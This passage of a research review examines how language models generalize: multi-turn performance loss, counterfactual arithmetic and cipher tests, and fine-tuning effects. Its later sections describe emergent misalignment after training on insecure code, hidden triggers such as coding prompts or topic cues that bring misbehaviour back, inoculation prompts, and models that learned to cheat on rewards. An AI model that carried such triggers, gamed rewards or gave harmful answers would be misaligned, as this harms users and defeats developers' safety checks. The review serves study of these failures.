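Across all models and tasks, scores were 39% lower on average when requests were split than with the original instructions. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller fall, from 90% to 65%.) Models retained 95.1% of their original performance when the pieces were given in a single list, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Reasoning may help less here than with random letters because it cannot supply information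 the user has not yet given.

Laban and colleagues divided the drop in performance into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. They define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over ten runs of the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the requests lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, so they conclude that models become much less reliable but only slightly less able.

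That conclusion depends partly on the measures. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only six, both scores are 100, so this large drop in the chance of success counts entirely as lost reliability. The result still shows that models can often complete a split request, which matters to a user willing to try again.

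Random sampling was not the main cause of the unreliability. With the model's temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points on the original instructions but still 29.7 on split requests, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. The number of pieces also mattered little, since in a smaller test on 31 instructions, two models became unreliable as soon as the request had two parts.

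### Whether a split request is the same task

By the last turn, the model has the same information in both versions, so a careful assistant should be able to reach the same answer. But the split version also requires the model to notice that details are missing, ask for them or wait, and drop its earlier assumptions. The prompt did not warn the models that more details were coming. Translation does not require these extra skills, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it whole. Extra turns therefore do little harm by themselves if the model can complete each part as it arrives.

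The simulated user can also reword the pieces. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used a similar set-up and found that GPT-4o-mini, as the simulated user, worded a single clue in 11 different ways across 15 conversations. Laban and colleagues' list of pieces does not control for this later rewording, although their manual checks found that simulation errors disadvantaged the model in less than 2% of conversations.

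The splits can also be faulty. For *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), eight people checked a different set of split requests. They found that some pieces marked as necessary only confirmed what a reader would already assume, so the model could have answered earlier. After repairs and removals, 423 of the 504 conversations remained. Laban and colleagues' snowball problem also includes an unnecessary detail, that Jay's opponent is his sister, though this does not make the final answer less clear.

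The test may be easier than real use in some ways. Every conversation eventually supplies all the information, whereas real users may leave out a detail altogether or change their minds. A model can also make several attempts, because the conversation ends successfully as soon as it gives a correct answer.

Newer models have not clearly overcome the problem. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat performed worse over several turns than in a single turn. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) tested 22 model configurations on Chinese conversations that varied in length and included irrelevant topics. GPT-5.5 led on one of the benchmark's scores, but strict accuracy was low across the models. They tended to give too much weight to recent messages.

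### Why context changes answers

One explanation for models' lower scores on split requests is that they answer too early and then rely on their own mistakes. Laban and colleagues tested part of this by adding a final message that repeated every piece of the request. GPT-4o's average score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same pieces in one list with no earlier conversation. The earlier conversation therefore still lowered the score after the model had the full request. The model's own replies are the most likely cause, but this test did not separate their effect from that of the user's earlier messages.

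Another possibility is that models have had too little practice with such conversations. *TurnWise* links the weak multi-turn results of the Olmo 3 models to their developers' lack of attention to multi-turn data. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to wait until it had enough information and then answer as it would in a single turn. Its accuracy on split requests rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. This shows that training can recover much of the loss, but it does not prove that a scarcity of multi-turn data caused it. Testing that would require varying the amount of multi-turn data while keeping the rest of the training the same.

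Long prompts may also spread a model's attention too thinly. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, using weights that add up to 1. If one relevant token has a score s and each of n irrelevant tokens has a score of 0, the relevant token's weight is

eˢ / (eˢ + n).

With s = 5, this weight falls from 60% to 1.5% as n grows from 100 to 10,000. With s = 12, it is still 94% at n = 10,000, so a model that learns to separate relevant from irrelevant tokens strongly enough can avoid the problem. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Laban and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring attention. The explanation also fits poorly with the instability caused by ten tokens and the losses after only two turns, though it could still contribute in longer prompts.

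*Llama See, Llama Do* describes a different mechanism, contextual entrainment, in which a model becomes more likely to produce any token that appeared in its prompt, even an irrelevant one. This could explain why a model uses a number from a distracting sentence. It is a weaker explanation for the effect of random letters, because the letters have almost nothing in common with the questions or answers. Zhang and colleagues do not settle what causes that instability.

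## Tests that alter a familiar problem

The tests in the previous section changed the text around a question. Researchers can also change the question itself while keeping the method that solves it. If a model has learned that method, its accuracy should not depend on the names in a problem, on the particular numbers, or on which of several equally difficult conventions the problem uses. A drop in accuracy suggests that the model learned something narrower, and the kind of change that causes the drop gives a clue to what it learned:

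| What the model has learned | New names or numbers | An unusual convention, with its rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to particular questions | Large drop | Large drop |
| A procedure for the usual form of the task | Little change | Large drop |
| A general procedure, with occasional slips | Little change | Little change |

These predictions hold only if the altered problem is as hard as the original, and most disputes about these tests concern that condition.

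### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and in a "counterfactual" form with a changed rule. One task was adding two-digit numbers, and its counterfactual form used bases other than 10. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so when a column adds up to nine, you write 0 and carry 1. In 27 + 62, this happens in the right column, where 7 and 2 make nine, and again in the left, where 2, 6 and the carried 1 make nine. The answer is 100, whereas in base 10 it would be 89.

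The researchers also checked that the models understood each base by asking which number comes after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Base | Next number | Addition, direct answer | Addition, step by step | Step by step, after 16 solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
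| 11 | 91.0% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Wu and colleagues concede that the bases may not be equally hard, since base 11 has an extra digit and sums in base 9 tend to be longer. But difficulty alone does not explain why GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, because sums in base 8 are even longer. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so GPT-4's training data probably included more examples of them.

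GPT-4 added four-digit numbers in base 10 correctly 83.4% of the time. There are 81 million pairs of such numbers, so it had not simply memorised the sums. In base 9, its accuracy was only 14.6%. This drop fits a procedure tied to the usual form of the task, but the last column of the table suggests that the procedure was partly general. Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained after GPT-4 was shown 16 solved examples. However, those examples contain at most 32 of the 81 possible pairs of base-9 digits, so GPT-4 must have worked out many of the others.

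One exception also fits the frequency explanation. Google's PaLM-2, reasoning step by step, gave the right coordinates for objects in 84% of cases with the usual compass directions and in 95% with north and south swapped. The researchers suggest this is because some plotting software measures vertical coordinates downwards from the top.

### Common tasks and likely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared language models' accuracy on a task with how often the task appears in web text. One task was decoding shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The method is the same for every shift, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common than the rest in C4, a public collection of web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and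 online forums use 13.

The researchers told GPT-4 which shift to use, gave it an example and asked it to decode 100 sentences from a news site. It decoded 82% correctly with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which can hardly be harder than both. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with any other shift.

GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent English. For one message encoded with a shift of 8, it wrote "Say what you, think and then be silent." when the right answer was "But this time, there may also be another reason". McCoy and colleagues therefore also varied how likely the answer was as text. For one simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages whose answers were ordinary sentences, but only 13% of those whose answers were improbable strings of words. A model that gets some letters wrong can repair them by guessing a plausible sentence,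 but only if the right answer is plausible. Accuracy on ordinary sentences thus overstates how well the model carries out the decoding itself.

The same contrast appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 correctly computed 9/5 of a number plus 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, in 33% of cases. It correctly computed 7/5 of a number plus 31, a formula with no common use, in 0% of cases.

GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, by far the most common shift in C4, so frequency does not fully predict performance. C4 may also differ from GPT-4's training data, and McCoy and colleagues did not vary that data, so their results show only a correlation. However, models trained from scratch on letter puzzles failed in a similar way when their training left out a combination of operations.

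### New numbers in school arithmetic

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 school arithmetic problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then made 50 variants of each. In one original problem, someone has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The tube must contain 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls. The variants need the same calculation with different numbers.

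Of the 25 models tested, 21 typically did worse on the variants than on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 82.1%, while the drops for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B were negligible. Changing the numbers had a larger effect than changing the names. Scores also varied between sets of 100 variants. The gap between the best and worst sets was more than 12 points for Gemma-2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were imitating solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

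They also found that accuracy fell as they added clauses to a problem. For example, a 60-minute phone call costs $31 if the price is $0.60 per minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 per minute after that. If an added clause lowers the price to $0.30 per minute after the 25th minute, the call costs $24. The second problem takes more steps, so lower accuracy on it does not show that a model lacks the procedure.

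### Statistical objections

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argue in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that chance explains the variation in scores between question sets. If a model has an 80% chance of solving any given question, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points. The best of 50 such sets would beat the worst by about 18 points, more than the gaps Mirzadeh and colleagues reported.

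Their other objection is that the variants contain larger numbers. In the toy template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot reproduce the original problem, which has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in plain addition, then estimated how often they would get all three sums in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones, a gap of 4.5 points that is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points, which fits its negligible drop. However, these estimates cover only one of the 100 templates.

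Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. They allowed for differences in difficulty between templates by modelling the log odds of a right answer as

a_t + bV + cγ,

where a_t is the baseline for template t, V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem. For the original toy problem, γ is 5.1. For a variant with 60 blocks, 70 animals, 50 rings and a total of 300, it is 7.8.

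Without γ, the difference between originals and variants was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models. Numbers were larger overall in the variants than in the originals, and adding γ removed the significance for four of those eight models. A non-significant result does not rule out a drop, since 100 templates may be too few to detect a small one. All 25 models in the original study answered the same 100 original problems, so if those problems were slightly easier than the variants, most models would show a drop. This could explain why 21 of them did worse on the variants.

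Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the solved examples in the prompt to investigate why the eight models failed. For phi-2, the difference was no longer significant when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. For gemma-2b, the same happened when the solutions began by listing the given quantities, which suggests that the model had been losing track of them. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which the researchers found no better explanation than patterns learned in training. These diagnoses are tentative because they rest only on the models' answers, and all the models were older ones with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

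Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops when they added irrelevant statements to problems, but *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) found no significant drop in GPT-4o or two newer models after removing those that could reasonably affect the answer.

### Signs of leaked test questions

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested sample contamination as one reason for higher scores on the originals. A simple calculation shows how much of it that would take. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of the original questions and solves the rest as accurately as it solves the variants, with accuracy a. Its accuracy on the originals is then

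m + (1 − m)a.

Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the originals and 82.1% on the variants, so m would have to be about 33%. If larger numbers account for 4.5 points of the drop, as they might in the toy problem, m falls to about 10%. A modest drop can therefore mean a lot of leakage or very little, depending on how closely the variants match the originals in difficulty.

New variants can reveal memorised answers but not domain contamination. A model that has trained on thousands of similar word problems will do well on the variants even if it cannot solve an unfamiliar kind of problem. The GSM-Symbolic variants are also public, so newer models may have trained on them.

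### A problem with almost no arithmetic

*Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) avoids most of the difficulty with large numbers by using one very simple problem. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister.

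Nezhurina et al. varied a problem without changing its structure or difficulty, and the accuracy of most leading models fluctuated strongly. Many models scored close to zero despite high scores on standard benchmarks. Control problems of a similar form ruled out difficulty reading the sentences or numbers as the cause. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, did clearly better, but the accuracy of even DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini fluctuated.

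This result is harder to explain away than the GSM-Symbolic results, because the answer requires adding only 1. The models succeed on some variations and fail on others, which suggests that they have a procedure they use only some of the time. A model that had memorised a single answer would fail on nearly every variation, and one with a reliable general procedure would succeed on nearly all of them. The researchers also argue that leaked test questions may have inflated the models' benchmark scores, but a low score on this problem is not enough to show this.

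### Models that know the numbers but use other cues

A model can also know the facts it needs and still choose an answer without using them. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, and separately asked for each river's length. The comparisons covered ten attributes, including building height and city population. Comparing the numbers a model gave usually produced the right answer more often than asking the model to compare the two items directly.

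Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that might explain this: the order in which the question mentions the two things, how popular each one is on Wikipedia and related sites, and how closely its name is associated with words such as "longest". These cues often correlate with the truth and with each other. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is the tallest mountain. They therefore selected comparisons in which each cue favoured the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of whether the model's own numbers were right.

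The risk ratio measures each cue's weight. It is a model's accuracy when the cue favours the right answer divided by its accuracy when the cue favours the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue has no effect. For a model with 60% accuracy overall, a ratio of 1.2 means about 65% accuracy when the cue helps and 55% when it misleads.

| Cue | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order of mention | Up to almost 2 (Qwen3-1.7B) |
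| Popularity | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words such as "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | About 1.5 in the largest models |

The order of the two names was the strongest of the three cues in every model, and in most of the small and medium-sized models it mattered more than the model's own numbers. The order effect is an error, because swapping the names does not change the question. Popularity is a more reasonable guide when a model is unsure, and it would mislead less often in ordinary questions than in this balanced set.

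A simple statistical model that used only the three cues predicted the smallest models' choices better than those models' own numbers did. The largest models, with up to 32 billion parameters, relied more on their numbers when those numbers were accurate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made models of every size use their numbers more. The direct comparisons therefore understate what the models could work out, but they show that a model can have a fact and a way to use it, yet use neither.

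### Misleading objects in pictures

Models that answer questions about images have similar problems. A model may answer that it is raining when a picture shows someone holding an umbrella in sunshine. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 such patterns from GPT-4o's errors on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o made 11,225 errors on 55,911 questions and attributed 1,717 of those errors to a spurious correlation. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.

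For each of these cases, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same right answer. They kept the case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. They then tested 15 models on the originals, on the generated images with the misleading feature, and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table shows the results for five of the models.

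| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models did worse than random guessing on the original images, with the top two both scoring 37.9%. GPT-4o's low score is unsurprising, since the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. The other models' scores suggest that the models share many of the same associations, because a model must prefer wrong answers to score below chance. Ambiguous or mislabelled questions could also cause below-chance scores, though the human review should have removed many of these questions.

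Ten images per group is also a small sample. A model that was right half the time with or without the feature would still show a drop of 30 points or more in about 13% of cases. With three independent models, at least one would show such a drop in about a third of cases. Some of the 124 patterns may therefore be due to chance. Because of the selection, the scores do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

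Telling GPT-4o to look out for misleading features raised its accuracy on the originals from 16.1% to 41.9%. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some of the patterns. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4% on patterns it had not trained on, but fell by about 14 points on ordinary questions. It may have learned partly to use the whole scene and partly to avoid the obvious answer.

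### Unfamiliar environments and open problems

Models that could only repeat familiar procedures should fail on tasks designed to be unlike anything in their training. ARC-AGI-3 consists of such tasks, set in interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them, but the best score by a model at the test's release in March 2026 was 0.50%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

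Such scores are unlikely to come from memorised answers, because the foundation does not publish the environments used for them. Developers may have trained their models on similar environments since March, which would make the test more familiar than it was at first. But a player still has to work out the rules of each new environment, so a fixed set of answers would not be enough. The 37-point gap between the two set-ups also shows that a low score can reflect the software around a model as well as the model's abilities.

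Open mathematical problems, some of which models have now solved, provide another kind of evidence (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, September 2026). A model cannot have memorised a solution that nobody had found, although a problem listed as open sometimes turns out to have an overlooked solution in the literature. The model may still use familiar techniques, but it has to combine them in a new way.

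These successes are hard to reconcile with the broad claim that language models only match patterns from their training data. They are compatible with the evidence of inconsistency, because one correct proof solves an open problem even after many failed attempts. The tests with altered problems instead measure whether a model succeeds every time on versions that should be equally easy. Most results from these tests come from models released before 2026, so they do not show how much inconsistency remains in a model like GPT-6 Astra.

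## Fine-tuning experiments on behaviour in new contexts

Fine-tuning data usually covers a small part of what people will later ask a model to do. But fine-tuning changes parameters that the model uses for every input, so it can also change behaviour on inputs unlike that data. The model may fail to apply a new skill to some inputs where the developer wants it, or may show a new behaviour in unintended contexts. Experimenters can study both problems by fine-tuning copies of one model on different datasets, although they rarely control what the model learned in pretraining.

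### Feature distortion

An early explanation of how fine-tuning can harm robustness came from image classification. An image network has a feature extractor, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a head, the last layer, which turns those numbers into an answer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared training both parts (full fine-tuning), training only a new head (linear probing), and training the head first and then the whole network. The table gives average accuracy over ten shifts, such as training on satellite images of North America and testing on images of Africa and Europe.

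| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

A small example shows how full fine-tuning can reduce out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Suppose a model's output is v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ belong to the feature extractor and v is the head. The correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so fine-tuning only needs to set v to 2. But x₂ is 0 in every fine-tuning example.

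Linear probing finds v = 2, which is correct for all inputs. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together and stops when their product is 2, at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. It leaves b₂ at 1, because b₂ has no effect on the training examples. The resulting model is correct on all the training data, but it outputs 1.25 instead of 2 when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1. Full fine-tuning that starts from linear probing's v = 2 changes nothing, because the training error is already zero.

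Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks with good pretrained features. Their evidence that it happens in deep networks is mixed. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images further than those of OOD images, as predicted, but only slightly (0.0188 against 0.0167). The theory also predicts that stopping early will not help. Even when the researchers used the OOD test data to decide when to stop, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing.

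Full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on two rebuilt test sets that closely resemble the training data, including ImageNetV2. Linear probing had its largest advantage, 24 points, when networks trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. But full fine-tuning was also less accurate on new sketches, so that result is not a trade-off between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Linear probing does not always improve robustness either. Training a new head on ImageNet did not raise CLIP's average accuracy on shifted tests. Another possible remedy is to average a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

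### Imitation and reward

Fine-tuning can train a language model to imitate sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) or reward it for correct answers of its own (reinforcement learning). In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared how well each method prepares a model for a changed rule. They first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some supervised fine-tuning, then continued with one method or the other, using the same amount of computation for each.

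One task was a card game in which the model has to make 24 by arithmetic from the values of four cards, using each card once. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated this rule. With a jack, a king and two fours, for example, (10 × 10 − 4) / 4 equals 24 under the first rule, and 11 + 13 + 4 − 4 equals 24 under the second. The other task was following directions through a city. The model gave its moves as compass directions in training and as "left", "right" and so on in the test. Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw while keeping the rules the same.

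| Change in the test | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, cards shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words, city described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words, city shown in pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards after training on black ones | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
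| Other cities after training in New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Reinforcement learning improved results on every test, while supervised fine-tuning worsened them. The prompt stated the same rule in every training example, so a model could ignore that part of the prompt without losing accuracy. This may explain the collapse to 1.3%, but not the difference between the methods, because reinforcement learning also used only one rule.

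The paper's title is still stronger than its evidence. After reinforcement learning, the model solved only about one hand in seven under the new card values. With the same amount of computation, accuracy under those values rose by 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts at each problem, with feedback after each one, but by only 0.48 points when it had one attempt. Reinforcement learning failed completely without initial supervised fine-tuning, because the model's rambling answers gave the program nothing to reward. It also could not restore OOD performance after too much supervised fine-tuning. Chu and colleagues tested one model on two tasks, so the result may not hold for every use of the two methods.

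*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes later work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that learned to cheat for rewards during reinforcement learning. These models then misbehaved in other settings too.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The user had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not warn about them. The team then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for.

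The model gave misaligned answers, including dangerous advice and praise for Nazis, about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 65% when the prompts were changed to resemble coding tasks.

Two control datasets help to narrow down the cause. One had the same requests but secure code. The other had the same insecure code, but users said they needed it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so training on insecure code was not enough to cause it. The combination of harmful answers and unsuspecting users seems to have mattered.

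The fine-tuning data fits both a narrow rule, such as "write insecure code when asked for code", and a broad one, such as "harm the user", so the data does not determine which one the developer intended. CoinRun's training levels had the same ambiguity between reaching the coin and going right. GPT-4o generalised too broadly here, unlike the models trained on letter strings, which generalised too narrowly.

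Some of the effect may come from fine-tuning itself, which can erode a model's earlier safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted answers to the same questions.

### Mitigations that leave a trigger

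Dubiński and colleagues tested three ways of preventing or removing emergent misalignment. All three made models look much safer on the standard questions, but cues from the training context could still bring the bad behaviour back. They call this conditional misalignment.

The researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the eight questions both in their standard form and with a coding prompt, which told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

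| Insecure code in the mix | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | At most 0.4% | 22.3% | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | At most 0.4% | 25.0% | At most 2.1% | 43.3% |

Reducing the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% in a training mix with harmless conversations lowered GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers with the coding prompt by less than 3 percentage points. One likely reason is that the harmless conversations show the model how to behave in conversation but not when writing code. In the mixed data, a coding context still predicts a harmful answer.

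The trigger can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than on a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. The remaining failures came from two of the eight questions.

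**Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model will not behave that way without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model then gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking", but the same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

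Even an instruction that means the opposite of the one used in training can trigger the trained behaviour. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time when a prompt used that format. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost eliminated this when the test had no such instruction, but the rate was close to 100% when the instruction was included. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts triggered the behaviour.

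Inoculation left less misalignment when the training answers came from the model itself. In a test with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1's misalignment rate with the exact training instruction was 11.6% after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training answers also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% with the reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it from the same answers.

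The researchers also retested the control in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, and found that it did not completely prevent misalignment, at least in GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 models trained on it were still almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but their misalignment rate rose to 7.1% when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, at 0.3%.

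Dubiński and colleagues knew what was in the fine-tuning data, so they could guess which cues to try. A developer who does not know that some of the data is harmful would have much more trouble finding the trigger.

### Harmless data, harmful answers

Removing every harmful example would not entirely solve the problem, because an answer that is right in one context can be wrong in another. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of advice to keep data. Researchers should usually keep their data so that others can check their results, but keeping data from the users of a mobile app could violate their privacy.

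Researchers fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs in which keeping or sharing data was appropriate. They then asked the models similarly structured questions about sensitive personal data. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% before fine-tuning to 11.9–31.2% afterwards. In a similar test, models trained on advice about choosing farm animals by sex gave sexist advice about people in 29.2–51.1% of answers.

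Unlike emergent misalignment, this effect stayed mostly within the matching subject. Models trained on the data-keeping examples gave misaligned answers to less than 1% of the general questions used to test for emergent misalignment. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help, but 50 good answers about privacy brought the rate back to about its original level. To use this fix, a developer would first have to know that privacy was at risk.

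The test questions were deliberately close to the training questions, so the rates do not show how often this happens after ordinary fine-tuning. When Bakman and colleagues reworded the test questions as differently as possible, the rates fell but stayed well above those before fine-tuning, so overlapping words explain only part of the effect.

### Distance from the fine-tuning data

In most of these experiments, bad behaviour is more common on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this resemblance can predict misalignment before fine-tuning. The study used six open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and four datasets of insecure code or bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. It tested the models on 822 prompts from real users that a model could answer harmfully.

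For each prompt, they took the hidden state h at its last token, from a layer of the model before fine-tuning. They measured its distance from μ, the average hidden state for the training prompts, as

1 − cos(h, μ),

where cos(h, μ) is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100.

The researchers sorted the prompts by distance from the training data, divided them into groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning, it was −0.07. Prompts closer to the training data therefore tended to produce more harmful answers, but only after fine-tuning.

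Averaging over groups makes this relation look stronger than it is for single prompts. Suppose the correlation for single prompts is r, the relation is linear, and everything else that affects the scores is independent of distance. The squared correlation for groups of 20 is then about

r² / (r² + (1 − r²)/20).

If r is −0.22 for single prompts, the correlation for groups is about −0.71, so distance could explain only about 5% of the variation between single prompts and still give a result like this one. Li and colleagues also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, although the relation appeared in many layers.

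For the three advice datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to give a harmful answer. This was not true of insecure code, so open-endedness cannot explain the whole relationship.

Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. Li and colleagues compared the same content written as advice and as code, and the code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average. The test questions were ordinary conversation, so the advice format was closer to them. However, the format may also change how harmful an answer seems, since telling a patient to do something dangerous is worse than writing a function that returns the same advice as text.

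Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions instead of group averages. Their statistical model used hidden states from before fine-tuning and explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards. But fitting it required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a developer could not have used it to predict problems before fine-tuning. The statistical model may also have partly detected questions that tend to get harmful answers from any model, since scores after fine-tuning had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the original pretrained model.

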